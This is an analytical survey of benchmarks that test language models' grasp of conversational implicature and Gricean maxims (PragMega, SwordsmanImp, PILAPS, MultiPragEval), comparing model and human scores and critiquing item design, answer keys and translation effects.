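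Hu and colleagues expected scrambling to disrupt people, especially scrambling of the words, but they did not test anyone on the scrambled items. Without human scores, nobody can say whether the models' tolerance of scrambling was unusual. A person given the vase story with its sentences out of order would surely work out what happened. Many people would guess that a child was covering something up even from the jumbled words ("vase", "breaks", "mother's", "dog") and four grammatical answer options.

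Accuracy on the metaphor items held up fairly well without the story but poorly when the story's words were shuffled, probably because removing the story left the character's remark whole, while shuffling broke it up. "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" can be understood on its own, but the comparison is lost when the words are scattered. So the metaphor items depend heavily on the remark, while the maxims items depend on material elsewhere in the story, though apparently not on the order of its words.

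Hu and colleagues also compared people and models item by item. On indirect speech, irony, maxims and metaphor, the larger models tended to give the correct option a higher probability on items that more people got right. The researchers took this as a sign that people and models respond to similar cues, such as a sentence stating that a character becomes angry. Differences in the quality of the answer options would produce the same correlation, since an obviously right answer is easier for both than a doubtful one.

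### Noticing a breach and finding a motive

Answering "Why has Jane responded like this?" requires noticing that the reply is odd and working out what Jane was trying to achieve. Hu and colleagues thought the first task might be easy for a language model, because a reply that breaks a maxim is often unusually long, strangely constructed or unrelated to what came before. They were less sure about the second.

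The question makes the first task easier still. People seldom ask why someone responded in a certain way unless the response was strange, so the wording suggests a hidden reason. Every story in the maxims task has one, because a character always flouts a maxim. Since the literal option is never correct, a model could always rule it out and guess among the other three. Its expected score would rise from 25% to 33% even if it had no idea of the speaker's motive.

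The motive can be very hard to find even when the breach is obvious. In another maxims item, Lenny asks his wife Marcie what they will have for breakfast. She promises "a hard-boiled egg cooked in hot water" and toast done evenly on both sides, which is obviously too much information. The official explanation is that Marcie thinks her husband expects too much of breakfast, but she might equally be teasing him or repeating his own instructions. A reader reaches the official answer mainly by ruling out the other options: that she is good at cooking eggs, that she considers breakfast the main meal, and that she wants him to know how it was made.

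A fairer test of the first task would include remarks that break no maxim, for which the literal reading is correct. Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote such a test for their 2026 model of interpretation. Each of their 24 stories has five alternative remarks, including one meant to break no maxim or other assumption. Their model also handles the two tasks separately, with one component that checks whether the speaker has broken an assumption and another that generates interpretations. They tested it on these stories and on the items from Hu and colleagues.

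### Two explanations that fit the same answers

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel theory of mind. None of the models in the 2022 experiments had a component designed for it. Hu and colleagues offered two explanations for the models' success.

The first explanation is that the models have nothing like a theory of mind and find the answers from low-level cues in the language. The evidence cited for this comes from studies in which language models failed standard tests of reasoning about false beliefs, or passed them but failed after small changes. If this explanation is right, some human understanding of implied meaning may also come from the statistics of language, without reasoning about minds.

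The second is that the models learned a rough theory of mind as a by-product of predicting text. Stories are full of people who act on what they believe and want, so a program that keeps track of those beliefs and desires should predict the next sentence better. Even if the models did learn this ability, they might not need it to answer the PragMega items.

The data don't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict correct answers to ordinary stories about ordinary motives. Both also predict lower accuracy when the story is removed, since it contains the cues and the information about what the characters know. The scrambling results fit the first explanation better, but a model with some grasp of motives could still recognise a familiar situation from its vocabulary.

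Hu and colleagues acknowledged that the items were not designed to settle the matter. That would take stories in which a character's knowledge changes while nearly all the words stay the same. If the latte story included a sentence saying that Jane had not heard Leslie's question, her remark would be ordinary small talk and the literal option would be right. A model that relied on the contrast between men and lattes would still choose the evasion option.

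### Putting the theory into the prompt

Kim and colleagues had raised LUDWIG scores with worked examples of Gricean reasoning, but hadn't checked whether plain step-by-step reasoning would have done as well. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) made that comparison on PragMega in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, using six prompts without worked examples. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked the model to think step by step first. Two more each summarised one theory, either Grice's or relevance theory, and told the model to reason accordingly. The last two only named the theory.

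Across five of the seven tasks, excluding humour and coherence, all six models scored roughly 3 to 10 percentage points higher with the summary of Grice than with either plain prompt. GPT-4o rose from 87.7% with step-by-step reasoning to 94.0% with the summary, above the human baseline. The results were less consistent on the maxims items alone.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice named | Grice summarised | Relevance theory summarised |
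|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 78% | 83% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 53% | 64% | 68% | 63% |
| phi-4 | 65% | 64% | 66% | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 53% | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 40% | 49% | 51% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 48% | 51% | 49% | 44% |

Plain reasoning lowered the score of every model except GPT-4o. The summary of Grice raised the scores of the top three models in the table by 8 to 12 points over what they got with their better plain prompt, and made little difference to the others.

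These gains rest on very few questions. Sato and colleagues used 95 maxims questions, which appear to be 19 different items in five orders each. If so, one item is worth about 5 points, and GPT-4o's gain of 11 points over step-by-step reasoning amounts to two items. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so the scores would shift a little in a second run. The overall result is more convincing than the maxims result because it covers 520 questions and is in the same direction for all six models.

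Some of the benefit may have little to do with Grice. Sato and colleagues tried irrelevant theories, including graph theory, and these mostly lowered the scores. They also invented a "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", according to which anything said within 50 centimetres of the hearer is a command. GPT-4o scored 90.0% when given only the name of this theory and 90.2% when given only the name of Grice's. Perhaps the word "pragmatic" was enough to suggest that the speaker meant more than the literal words.

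The full summaries did better than any of these controls, so their content evidently mattered. But the summary of Grice also includes the advice that when a remark seems to conflict with a maxim, the speaker must mean something more than the literal meaning or different from it. This advice is well suited to a test in which every maxims item has a hidden meaning. A prompt that gave the advice without the theory would have been a useful further control. Adding plain remarks to the test would also have helped, by showing whether the summary makes a model find hidden meanings where there are none.

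The answer key limits the score any prompt can achieve. One item that GPT-4o missed with every prompt concerns a teacher who tells the principal, "This one is really sharp," about a new pupil who did badly in her entrance examination. In the key, the remark is sarcastic, but the teacher might have met the girl and disagreed with the examination. Sato and colleagues suspected that the item needs more context to have a definite answer. They added that if several items are like this, models such as GPT-4o may already be close to the highest score the test allows.

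The items have also been public since 2022, so recent models may have seen them in training. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) adapted the irony, metaphor and humour tasks into Slovene. They reduced that risk by publishing the answers to only 5 of the 105 items in their version. They also had to rewrite many items. In the English original, a mother calls her son's new girlfriend "100% polyester", meaning she seems insincere. In the Slovene version, the mother says the girlfriend is playing blind mice, a children's game.

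## Broken maxims in television dialogue: SwordsmanImp and PILAPS

Conversations often take longer to build up to an implicature than PragMega's short stories do, and good multi-turn examples are hard to find. Two benchmarks take their examples from situation comedies, where characters often say one thing and mean another. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced SwordsmanImp, which has 200 questions from the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. PILAPS, published in November 2026, combines new sitcom questions with older test items in both English and Chinese.

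### Choosing and labelling the dialogues

*My Own Swordsman* follows the staff of an inn in Ming-dynasty China. Three of the researchers, all with at least two years' training in linguistics, searched the scripts for conversations in which a character breaks a maxim on purpose. They also checked that each supposed implicature could be cancelled. The chosen dialogues average almost seven turns. If a reader would need to know about the characters' relationships or something visible on screen, the researchers added that information in brackets at the start of the dialogue.

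They split Grice's four maxims into nine narrower rules to decide which maxims each line breaks. Quantity, for example, became one rule against saying too little and another against saying too much. A line that breaks any of these rules counts as breaking the maxim the rule came from, so one line can break several maxims.

The researchers wrote four options for each question: the correct interpretation, a literal one that restates the line in plain terms, and two distractors that stay on topic but don't follow from the dialogue. Three doctoral students in linguistics then answered all 200 questions and discussed their mistakes with the researchers.

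In one item, Xiaoguo is scolding a girl called Wei. Wei complains that her parents nagged her enough at home, and now that she has finally sneaked out, Xiaoguo is nagging her too. When Xiaoguo picks up on the words "sneaked out", Wei replies that she meant skating, which uses the same Chinese character. She says the capital is covered in ice and she left on skates.

| Option, in translation | Type |
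|---|---|
| Wei realised she had let slip that she sneaked out, and tried to cover it up by saying she meant skating | Correct |
| Wei skated out of her home in the capital | Literal |
| Wei really enjoys skating | Distractor |
| Wei was afraid of the cold, so she left the capital | Distractor |

The researchers labelled Wei's reply as a breach of quality, quantity and manner, because it is false, says too much and is not brief.

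This is probably not an implicature. Wei seems to want Xiaoguo to believe the literal reading, the skating story, while the correct option describes what she is trying to hide. Grice would call that quietly violating a maxim, unless the excuse is so feeble that she is openly joking. Seeing through a lie takes some understanding of other people, but it is a different task from working out what a speaker means to convey.

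The correct option is also the longest on average, at 19.2 Chinese characters, compared with 16.4 for the literal one and about 12 for each of the two distractors. A model with a mild preference for longer answers would therefore tend to avoid the distractors. Yue and colleagues gave only the averages, so it isn't clear how many questions a program could get right by always choosing the longest option.

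### Results from 2023

Yue and colleagues tested eight models, all now obsolete, on questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. For the four OpenAI models, they read the written answers and decided by hand which option the model had chosen. For the four open models, they used likelihood scoring, which takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. They later collected written answers from the open models too.

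| Model | Most probable letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 94.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | 55.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | – | 24.0% |
| CausalLM | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| BLOOMZ | 52.5% | 35.5% |
| OpenBuddy-Llama2 | 42.5% | 21.5% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2 | 41.5% | 42.0% |

Ten native speakers averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32 questions, so GPT-4 matched people on this test in November 2023. CausalLM, a 14-billion-parameter model, came second in the published ranking, but only because of the scoring method. When it had to write its answers, it did not clearly choose an answer to more than half of the questions and scored well below GPT-3.5-Turbo.

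Text-davinci-002 did no better than guessing here, though it had scored above 60% on the PragMega tasks. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the longer dialogues, which often involve several kinds of indirect meaning at once. But this test was also in Chinese rather than English, and was scored on written answers rather than probabilities, so the length of the dialogues may have contributed little to the drop.

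The models' accuracy did not vary consistently with the maxim broken. GPT-4 scored above 90% on all four maxims, and the weaker models each had different strengths. This was surprising because psychologists had found that people are less sensitive to breaches of quantity than to other breaches. Yue and colleagues suggested that the differences disappeared because many of the dialogues break several maxims, but their own figures count against this. They assigned 76 dialogues to quality, 33 to quantity, 71 to relation and 62 to manner, a total of 242 labels for 200 dialogues. If every dialogue has at least one label, at most 42 can have more than one.

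Small samples are a simpler explanation. With 33 quantity questions, each one is worth 3 points, so only a large difference would stand out. The format may also hide differences, because a reader can choose the right interpretation without noticing which maxim the speaker broke.

### Asking models to explain the line

Multiple-choice questions include the right interpretation, so the model only has to recognise it. In a second experiment, Yue and colleagues removed the options, took 32 of the dialogues, and asked five models to explain what a particular line in each one implied. Fifteen linguistics students rated the explanations for fluency, logic and reasonableness, apparently on a five-point scale. Reasonableness meant how closely an explanation matched the researchers' own interpretation.

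In one dialogue, a young man named Shitou has been drinking heavily and showing off. His sister Xiangyu tells him to empty the whole jar in one go. He protests that it holds two and a half jin, a little over a kilogram, and she asks whether he can't drink fifty or sixty jin in one gulp. This is a much clearer case of flouting than Wei's excuse, since nobody could take her question as a serious estimate. Xiangyu implies that he has reached his limit and that she is fed up with him.

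GPT-4's explanation described Xiangyu as sarcastic and unhappy with her brother's behaviour. Yue and colleagues faulted it only for describing her irony as a challenge to how much he could drink. OpenBuddy's explanation was that she had come to accept his drinking, nearly the opposite of what she meant.

GPT-4 averaged 4.24 for reasonableness and GPT-3.5-Turbo 3.17, while the other three models, including CausalLM, scored between 2.1 and 2.4. Because CausalLM had scored 78.5% on the multiple-choice questions, Yue and colleagues took its low ratings as a sign that a model can be good at picking an interpretation and bad at producing one. That may be true, but CausalLM is a poor example because its ratings may have more to do with writing than with understanding. It often switched to English in the middle of a Chinese sentence, and it had trouble giving a definite answer even when it only had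 to choose an option. The change from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4 is easier to interpret, because both wrote fluent Chinese and differed mainly in how sensible their explanations were.

### Old questions and new dialogues in PILAPS

SwordsmanImp contains only sitcom dialogue, so a model's score on it can't show whether such dialogue is harder than a short story written for a test. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) applies the same procedure to both kinds of material. It has 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese.

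| Part | English source | Chinese source | Items per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed stories | PragMega | Adapted from the English | 165 |
| Yes-or-no replies | LUDWIG | Adapted from the English | 718 |
| Sitcom dialogue | *The Big Bang Theory* | *My Own Swordsman* | 60 |

A word-for-word translation could end up testing whether the reader knows a foreign idiom rather than whether they grasp implicature. Cao and colleagues therefore adapted the older items to Chinese culture as well as translating them. Three language models each wrote a Chinese version of every constructed story, and were told to give the characters Chinese names and rework expressions that would sound foreign. Human annotators rated how fluent each version was, whether it kept the original meaning and hints, and whether each wrong option still worked as the same kind of mistake. They then corrected the best version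 by hand.

For metaphors, the models first had to identify the comparison behind the English phrase and then find a natural way to make it in Chinese. Five jokes depended on English puns that nobody could adapt into Chinese, so Cao and colleagues dropped them from both languages. GPT-4o alone adapted all the yes-or-no replies, and annotators checked them. For example, one reply to "Are you a morning person?" is "I'm more of a night owl." The Chinese version uses a colloquial expression for a night owl that contains the word for "cat".

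The sitcom items cover humour, irony and maxims, with 20 items per task in each language. Hu and colleagues had found models furthest behind people on these three tasks. Cao and colleagues condensed scenes into short scenarios but kept the wording of the dialogue. They also replaced the characters' names with generic ones to make it harder for a model to recognise the programme.

That is only partial protection, because a model trained on the scripts could recognise the lines without the names. The problem is most serious for humour, where the correct option is the punchline from the script. In one item, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, and Daniel tells him to look on the bright side. When Jake asks what that is, the correct reply is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." The item is easier for someone who knows the characters love comic books, and easier still for someone who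 remembers the episode. For irony and maxims, Cao and colleagues wrote the options themselves, so remembering a scene would help with the context but not supply the answer.

### Scores on the maxims questions

Cao and colleagues tested eight models, asking each to give the number of the answer it chose. They averaged the results over three wordings of the instructions, though the wording made almost no difference. The table gives accuracy on the maxims questions, with 20 items in each column. The researchers did not collect human answers to the constructed items for this study.

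| Who or what answered | English constructed | English dialogue | Chinese constructed | Chinese dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85% | 65% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 52% | 75% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 43% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 43% | 50% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 47% | 50% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 40% | 32% | 27% |
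| Llama-3.2-3B | 63% | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| Native speakers | – | 79% | – | 91% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash scored eight points higher than the native speakers in English and one point lower in Chinese. With 20 items, however, those differences amount to only about one and a half questions in English and a fifth of a question in Chinese. The English and Chinese dialogues also come from different programmes, so the native speakers' scores of 79% in English and 91% in Chinese don't show that Chinese speakers are better at implicature.

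The human baseline comes from ten Cambridge students for each language. Their instructions were to go with their first natural interpretation and not to return to earlier answers. As with PragMega, more careful readers might have scored higher.

Some items may also have more than one defensible answer. In one English item, Mark tells Tom that he is ready to go home. Tom says that he has only just arrived, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." The correct option is that Tom can take Mark home straight away. The literal option is that Mark is pleased that their timing coincided. He probably is pleased, so a reader could choose this option and still have understood the hint.

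When Cao and colleagues averaged the scores for humour, irony and maxims, every model did worse on dialogue than on the constructed stories in both languages. In English, the eight models averaged about 65% on the stories and 50% on the dialogue. In Chinese, they averaged 61% and 48%. There were exceptions on the maxims questions alone, such as DeepSeek, which scored slightly higher on the Chinese dialogue than on the Chinese stories.

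Cao and colleagues suggested that the dialogues are harder because the reader has to combine information from several turns and pick up social cues that no narrator spells out. Seeing the English versions of the constructed items in training might also have helped the models, but this is unlikely to explain all of the drop, which was about as large in Chinese, where the adapted stories were new. People might also do worse on the dialogues than on the constructed items. Human scores show that the sitcom questions were answerable, but without human answers to the constructed items, nobody can say how much of the models' decline is specific to them.

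The yes-or-no replies can be checked against older results. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 85.8% in English and 88.9% in Chinese, while all eight models together averaged about 70% in both languages. Gemini's English score is close to the 86.2% that people averaged on LUDWIG in Ruis and colleagues' study, and little better than GPT-4's 82% from 2023. Models may have stopped improving on this test mainly because some of its official answers are wrong or debatable.

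Other scores on the replies look more like a problem with the format. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 65.8% in English, nine points below Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model that it beat on every constructed task. PILAPS presents both interpretations as numbered options, a format that had lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on the same dialogues.

Cao and colleagues also compared models by where they were developed. Averaged over all the tasks, the four Chinese models scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the four from English-speaking countries fell from 66% to 56%. Three of those four are versions of Llama, which each lost 11 to 15 points, while the fourth, Gemini, lost less than one. The group's drop therefore probably reflects how Meta trained Llama, including how little of its training text was in languages other than English. Cao and colleagues checked that the pattern survived when they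 left out any single model, but this always left at least two Llamas in the group. They acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its family.

### What kind of mistake the models made

Except in the two-option tasks, every wrong option in PILAPS belongs to one of four error categories. In a constructed maxims item, Lenny asks his date Bianka where she lives, and she replies, "I live on the moon." The correct option is that she does not want him to know her address. "Bianka is an alien" is a literal error. "Bianka is not educated" is a wrong-pragmatic error because it is a non-literal reading of her words, but the wrong one. The option that she is trying to make Lenny angry is an associative error, which draws on the situation but misses the point of the remark. Non-sequiturs, the fourth category, have no real connection to what the speaker meant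 and do not appear in the maxims questions.

Some of the category boundaries are debatable. For example, the option about trying to make Lenny angry describes a motive, so it could just as well be labeled wrong-pragmatic. The literal category is clearer, and Cao and colleagues based their main comparison between models and people on it. The table gives literal errors as a share of all wrong answers on the sitcom questions.

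| Task | English: models | English: people | Chinese: models | Chinese: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 38% | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Irony | 54% | 45% | 76% | 15% |
| Maxims | 65% | 60% | 36% | 17% |

The models' share was higher in every case, but some of the human figures are based on very few wrong answers. Native Chinese speakers gave only 18 wrong answers to the 200 maxims questions, and just 3 of these were literal.

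A share of errors also depends on how many errors there were, so the share of all answers in which the literal option was chosen is more informative. It can be calculated from the published accuracies. On the English maxims questions, the models chose the literal option in about 31% of their answers and people in 12.5%. On the Chinese ones, the figures were about 18% and 1.5%. The difference between models and people is therefore larger than the shares of errors for the English maxims questions suggest.

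These figures combine all eight models, and the weaker ones made most of the mistakes. Gemini and DeepSeek together gave only 77 of the 726 wrong answers on the English dialogues, so the tendency to choose literal readings is mostly that of Llama and the smaller Qwen models. Gemini made just 18 mistakes on the Chinese dialogues, which is too few to show a pattern, and literal readings were not the most common type among them.

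The models also didn't read the dialogues more literally than the short stories. On the English maxims questions, literal errors made up 72% of the models' mistakes on the stories and 65% on the dialogues. On the Chinese maxims questions, the share fell from 61% to 36%. The other wrong options made up more of the mistakes on the dialogues, perhaps because a longer conversation contains more material that can mislead the models.

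### Two ways of prompting for reasoning

Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts that made a model write out its reasoning before it answered. One asked it to think step by step. The other, which they called theory-of-mind prompting, asked about the speaker's thoughts, feelings or true intention. They then gave the model the question again, along with its reasoning, and it chose an option. The two prompts had opposite effects on the share of wrong answers that were literal.

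| Questions | Direct answer | Step by step | Speaker's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English constructed | 79% | 80% | 73% |
| Chinese constructed | 66% | 67% | 60% |
| English dialogue | 52% | 55% | 51% |
| Chinese dialogue | 47% | 51% | 46% |

The changes go in the same direction in all four rows, but most are small. Asking about the speaker's intention also raised accuracy on the dialogues by 3 points in English and 6 in Chinese. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 1 point in English and raised it by 2 in Chinese. Step-by-step reasoning helped more on the yes-or-no replies, adding about 6 points in English and 3 in Chinese.

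The prompt about intentions may have helped partly by hinting that the literal option was wrong. The best-performing of its three versions asked what the speaker thought or wanted "beyond the literal meaning". Sato and colleagues' summary of Grice gives a similar hint. On the constructed stories, the remaining mistakes shifted towards the other wrong options. Cao and colleagues pointed out that a model can avoid the literal reading without finding the intended one.

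*Pragmatic inference and mapping for conversational implicature* (2025) describes a prompting method that takes a model from the literal meaning of the words, through intermediate conclusions, to what the speaker implied. The method improved models' results on both LUDWIG and SwordsmanImp.

Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini can reason at length before they answer, but Cao and colleagues turned this ability off or kept it to a minimum so that it would not interfere with their prompts. This made the prompts easier to compare, but the PILAPS scores may not represent how these models perform in ordinary use.

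Full reasoning would probably have helped on the dialogues. Kou and colleagues ran the same models with built-in reasoning on and off, and reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 17.5 points on the indirect answers in Circa and by 10.1 points across six PUB tasks. Both depend heavily on context, as the sitcom questions do. But reasoning also made most of the models they tested read "some" and "or" more literally, so it does not help with every kind of implicature. Gemini may have had little to gain, since both of Cao and colleagues' prompts slightly lowered its overall score.

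## Separate scores for each maxim in four languages: MultiPragEval

Yue and colleagues found no consistent difference between the maxims, but they had only 33 questions about quantity. A group at Seoul National University wrote two tests with equal numbers of questions for each maxim, and models did best on quality in both. The tests give some reason to think that the answer options caused part of that difference.

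### The Korean questions

In *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 120 questions, 30 for each maxim. Four people with master's degrees in linguistics or related fields wrote the questions. In one question on the maxim of quality, Cheol-su is practising the violin, and Yeong-hee says, "My dog plays it better."

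The correct option is that Cheol-su plays terribly, and the literal one is that the dog plays the violin better than he does. A third option misreads the situation (he plays so well that he could move a dog), and the fourth is unrelated to it (he has a cat). Park and colleagues asked each question three times, with the options in different orders.

They also ran an open-ended version without answer options. The model saw the same context and remark and had to describe what the speaker meant. Three experts rated each description from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

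### Extending the test to four languages

*MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) doubled the earlier test's number of questions per maxim to 60 and added 60 in which the remark has only its literal meaning. This made 300 questions in Korean, and 1,200 with the English, German and Chinese versions. The machine translation service DeepL drafted the translations, and Korean linguists with an advanced command of each language corrected them and changed names and settings to suit the new readers. Native speakers with degrees in linguistics or related fields then checked the results.

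MultiPragEval also adds a fifth option, "None of the above", to every question, and it is the right answer to 20% of the questions. In one of these, Charlie says "I have a gift card" while Emily is choosing a drink in a café. He probably means that he can pay with it, but none of the other four options gives that meaning. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in English. Some of that success may come from a general tendency to choose "None of the above", since Llama 2 13B got 65% of these questions right in English but averaged only 27% on the four maxims.

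The literal questions test whether a model reads an implied meaning into a reply that has none. On PragMega's maxims items, a model could always rule out the literal option, but doing so here would lower its score. In one item, Emily asks when an assignment is due, and Charlie replies, "It's due next Thursday." The right answer restates his reply. The wrong answers are that he is asking for help, that he wants to postpone the assignment because he lacks confidence in English, and that he wants to finish it today.

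Nobody would be tempted by these, so the item can detect a model that always avoids literal options, but probably not one that reads too much into ordinary remarks. GPT-4 answered all the literal questions correctly in English.

### One question for each maxim

These are the English versions of four published items.

| Maxim | Context and remark | Right answer | Literal option |
|---|---|---|---|
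| Quantity | A student asks for more time for an assignment. The professor says, "Rules are rules." | The deadline can't be extended, because rules must be followed | Rules are rules |
| Quality | Emily, a PhD student, talks at length about a theory. Charlie says, "You're the professor." | Emily knows a lot but talks too much | Emily was hired as a professor |
| Relation | Emily asks why Charlie has so many oranges. He says, "My uncle lives in Florida." | His uncle sent the oranges | His uncle resides in Florida |
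| Manner | Charlie tells Emily he wants to go out with her. She says she likes him as a friend but isn't in the right frame of mind to meet someone | She doesn't want to go out with him | No such option |

The professor's remark is true whatever the rules are, so it gives the student no information unless it means something more. Charlie's remark to Emily is false, because she is still a student. His remark about his uncle doesn't answer her question until she connects Florida with oranges and guesses that the uncle sent some. Emily's reply to his confession is longer and vaguer than a plain "no".

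Each category covers several kinds of remark. Quality includes irony, exaggeration and misinformation, while manner includes ambiguity, double negatives, wordiness and events told in an odd order. In every category except quality, MultiPragEval also includes speakers who obey the maxim and still imply something, as Barb does when she says she has to work.

### Scores by maxim and language

Park and colleagues tested 15 models, all now superseded, and asked each question three times. Guessing would score 20%. The table gives the average across the 15 models, calculated from their published scores.

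| Language | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54% | 63% | 54% | 47% |
| German | 47% | 50% | 52% | 40% |
| Korean | 49% | 52% | 49% | 38% |
| Chinese | 42% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

Scores for manner were lowest in every language, and scores for quality were highest in all but German. Claude 3 Opus had the best overall scores, with 85% in English, 83% in German, 87% in Korean and 77% in Chinese. GPT-4 was 6 to 10 points behind. In English, GPT-4 scored much higher on quality (84%) than on quantity (65%). Claude 3 Opus scored 89% on both quality and relation in English, and did better on relation than on quality in Korean.

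Park and colleagues suggested that the pattern might be universal, because it recurred across languages. But the four versions are translations of the same questions, so the pattern could also come from the questions. Each maxim has 60 questions, so one question is worth about 1.7 points, and quality's nine-point lead over relation in English amounts to about five questions.

The overall scores also followed general ability closely. Park and colleagues ranked 11 models on the English questions and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The overall score therefore adds little to what a general test already shows about these models, and anything specific to implicature would have to come from the differences between maxims. The correlation doesn't show that understanding implicature depends on the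 same skills as MMLU, because almost any test would put Llama 2 7B well below Claude 3 Opus.

### Why quality may be easier

In the Korean study, Park and colleagues suggested that the answer options made quality easier. The literal reading of a quality item is often absurd, such as a dog playing the violin, so a model can reject it without knowing what the speaker meant. For relation and manner, the literal reading is often sensible. In one item, Charlie's uncle does live in Florida, and the question asks only for "the most appropriate meaning" of the remark.

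In one of the English quantity items, a friend asks about Charlie, who is late for a club meeting, and Emily replies, "Either he comes or he doesn't." The official answer is that Emily doesn't care, but GPT-4 chose the option that he may or may not come, which is a sensible literal reading of her reply.

If this explanation is right, the order of the maxims should change in the open-ended version, which has no options to reject. The table gives the average scores of the five models in the Korean study.

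| Format | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 61 | 73 | 50 | 54 |
| Open-ended | 72 | 68 | 78 | 67 |

Without the options, relation went from the lowest score to the highest, while quality fell from first to third. HyperCLOVA X, which NAVER built for Korean, changed the most, scoring 48 on relation with options and 88 without them. It evidently understood many remarks for which it had not chosen the right interpretation.

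The two rows use different scales because only open-ended answers can earn partial credit, so the overall rise doesn't show that the open-ended version was easier than the multiple-choice one. The change in the models' order is more informative, though uneven marking could have contributed to it. For example, Gemini Pro sometimes answered only "irony", which would probably earn a low rating even though it identifies how the remark works.

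The models also made different mistakes when they had no options to choose from. With options, their most common wrong choice was the literal reading. GPT-3.5 chose it 54% of the time, more often than the right answer. Without options, the most common mistake was to understand the situation but misread the implicature, and literal readings came second. The options therefore seem to have led the models to give literal readings more often.

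Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its score on the multiple-choice questions from 81% to 77%, and Park and colleagues thought this prompt encouraged literal readings. Four solved examples, one for each maxim, raised the score to 89%, though GPT-4 may also have inferred from them that the literal option was wrong.

The answer options explain less of the low score on manner, which was near the bottom in both formats. The item about Emily's refusal has no literal option. Manner may be harder to interpret, or its official answers may be more debatable. Human answers can help distinguish these possibilities from a weakness in the models.

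### What translation changed

MultiPragEval has no human baseline, but its Slovene version does. Brglez and Vintar translated all 300 questions, mainly from the English, with the help of translation students. They found some of the English hard to understand because it followed the Korean too closely. In some items, the English translators had adapted the remark to its new setting but not the answer options. They sometimes had to machine-translate the other language versions to find out what an item was supposed to mean.

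In one English item, Emily lives in the Middle East and returns to the United States for a holiday at a forest resort. When a friend asks how she liked it, she says, "It was so green." The options include that the holiday was unsatisfactory and that she was disappointed to have gone to "a forest beach instead of a beach", which makes little sense in English. Emily's reply might be a way to avoid saying that she was bored, but someone used to a dry landscape might equally be delighted, in which case "None of the above" would be right. In the Slovene version, a city-dweller goes to a cabin in the Pokljuka forest, and a nature park replaces the forest beach.

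Translation can change the inference, as other items that Park and colleagues printed show. In the Korean original of the oranges item, the fruit is tangerines and the uncle lives on Jeju Island, which is famous for them. People there often send them as gifts. The English version has a region known for its fruit but no such familiar custom. In the German version, the fruit becomes wine and the uncle runs a winery in Freiburg, which makes the connection much more obvious. The option that he lives in Freiburg no longer restates the remark, so it is less attractive as a literal answer.

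Translation can change whether an item fits its maxim. In Chinese, "You're the professor" became a question, "Are you a professor?" A question can be sarcastic, but it doesn't break the maxim of quality the way a false statement does. In another item, Emily sees Charlie come to work on a Sunday and says, "He's not even breathing." The official answer is that he works hard, but few English speakers would describe a hard worker that way. Llama 2 13B got the item right in Korean and chose the literal option in Chinese.

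These problems make it hard to compare a model's scores across languages. Several of the strongest models did better in Korean than in English, which is unusual because their training data probably contained far more English. Park and colleagues suggested that the original Korean test might have been in the models' training data, or that nuances had been lost in translation. Brglez and Vintar recommend writing new questions in each language.

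Brglez and Vintar's human baseline comes from 57 volunteers, who each answered 50 of the Slovene questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier and received their instructions in Slovene.

| Who or what answered | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 92% | 89% | 67% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 92% | 85% | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5-chat | 76% | 88% | 86% | 61% | 94% |
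| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 81% | 82% | 62% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 83% | 82% | 59% | 96% |

Manner was hardest for people too, and GPT-5 matched them on it. A low score for manner is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability that people have. The score may be low because the remarks are obscure or because readers disagree with the official answers.

GPT-5's largest gap was on quantity, where it scored 15 points below people. GPT-5-chat was only five points below them. The test has about 48 questions per category, so GPT-5's gap comes to about seven questions. GPT-5 was least accurate on quantity and manner, but only quantity was a weakness compared with people.

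### Whether one maxim fits each question

Scores by maxim also depend on sorting the questions correctly. MultiPragEval gives each question one label, whereas Yue and colleagues allowed several. Park and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa above 0.80 for most models, but this measures agreement among a model's answers over three runs, not agreement among people about which maxim a remark belongs to.

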